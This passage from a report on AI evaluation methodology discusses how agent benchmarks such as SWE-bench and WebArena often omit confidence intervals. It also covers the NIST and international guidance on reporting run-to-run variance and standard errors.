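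No count for agent evaluations covers as many papers, but the available evidence suggests the same pattern. FlyAOC lists five influential agent benchmarks whose original papers gave scores without formal intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. It attributes this partly to the cost of long agent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues note that some studies average three runs but still report no interval or test. Averaging makes the score more precise, but readers can't tell by how much without the individual results.

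Some recent work reports results more fully. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific results, follows a checklist for agent benchmarks and reports run-to-run variance. It also describes its limitations, chiefly the lack of a comparison with human researchers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the field, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

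Official guidance is also beginning to include reporting uncertainty. In January 2026, NIST announced draft practices for automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times ask NIST to also recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs. The researchers point out that two agents can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. Engineers can work on the first agent's failures, but they can't predict which tasks the second agent will fail next.

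The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, recommends reporting standard errors or intervals with every result and running several trials per test item. It does not cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. An evaluator with three agent runs per method can therefore use it to decide what to record, but not to judge whether 6 incidents against 1 reflects a real difference between the methods.
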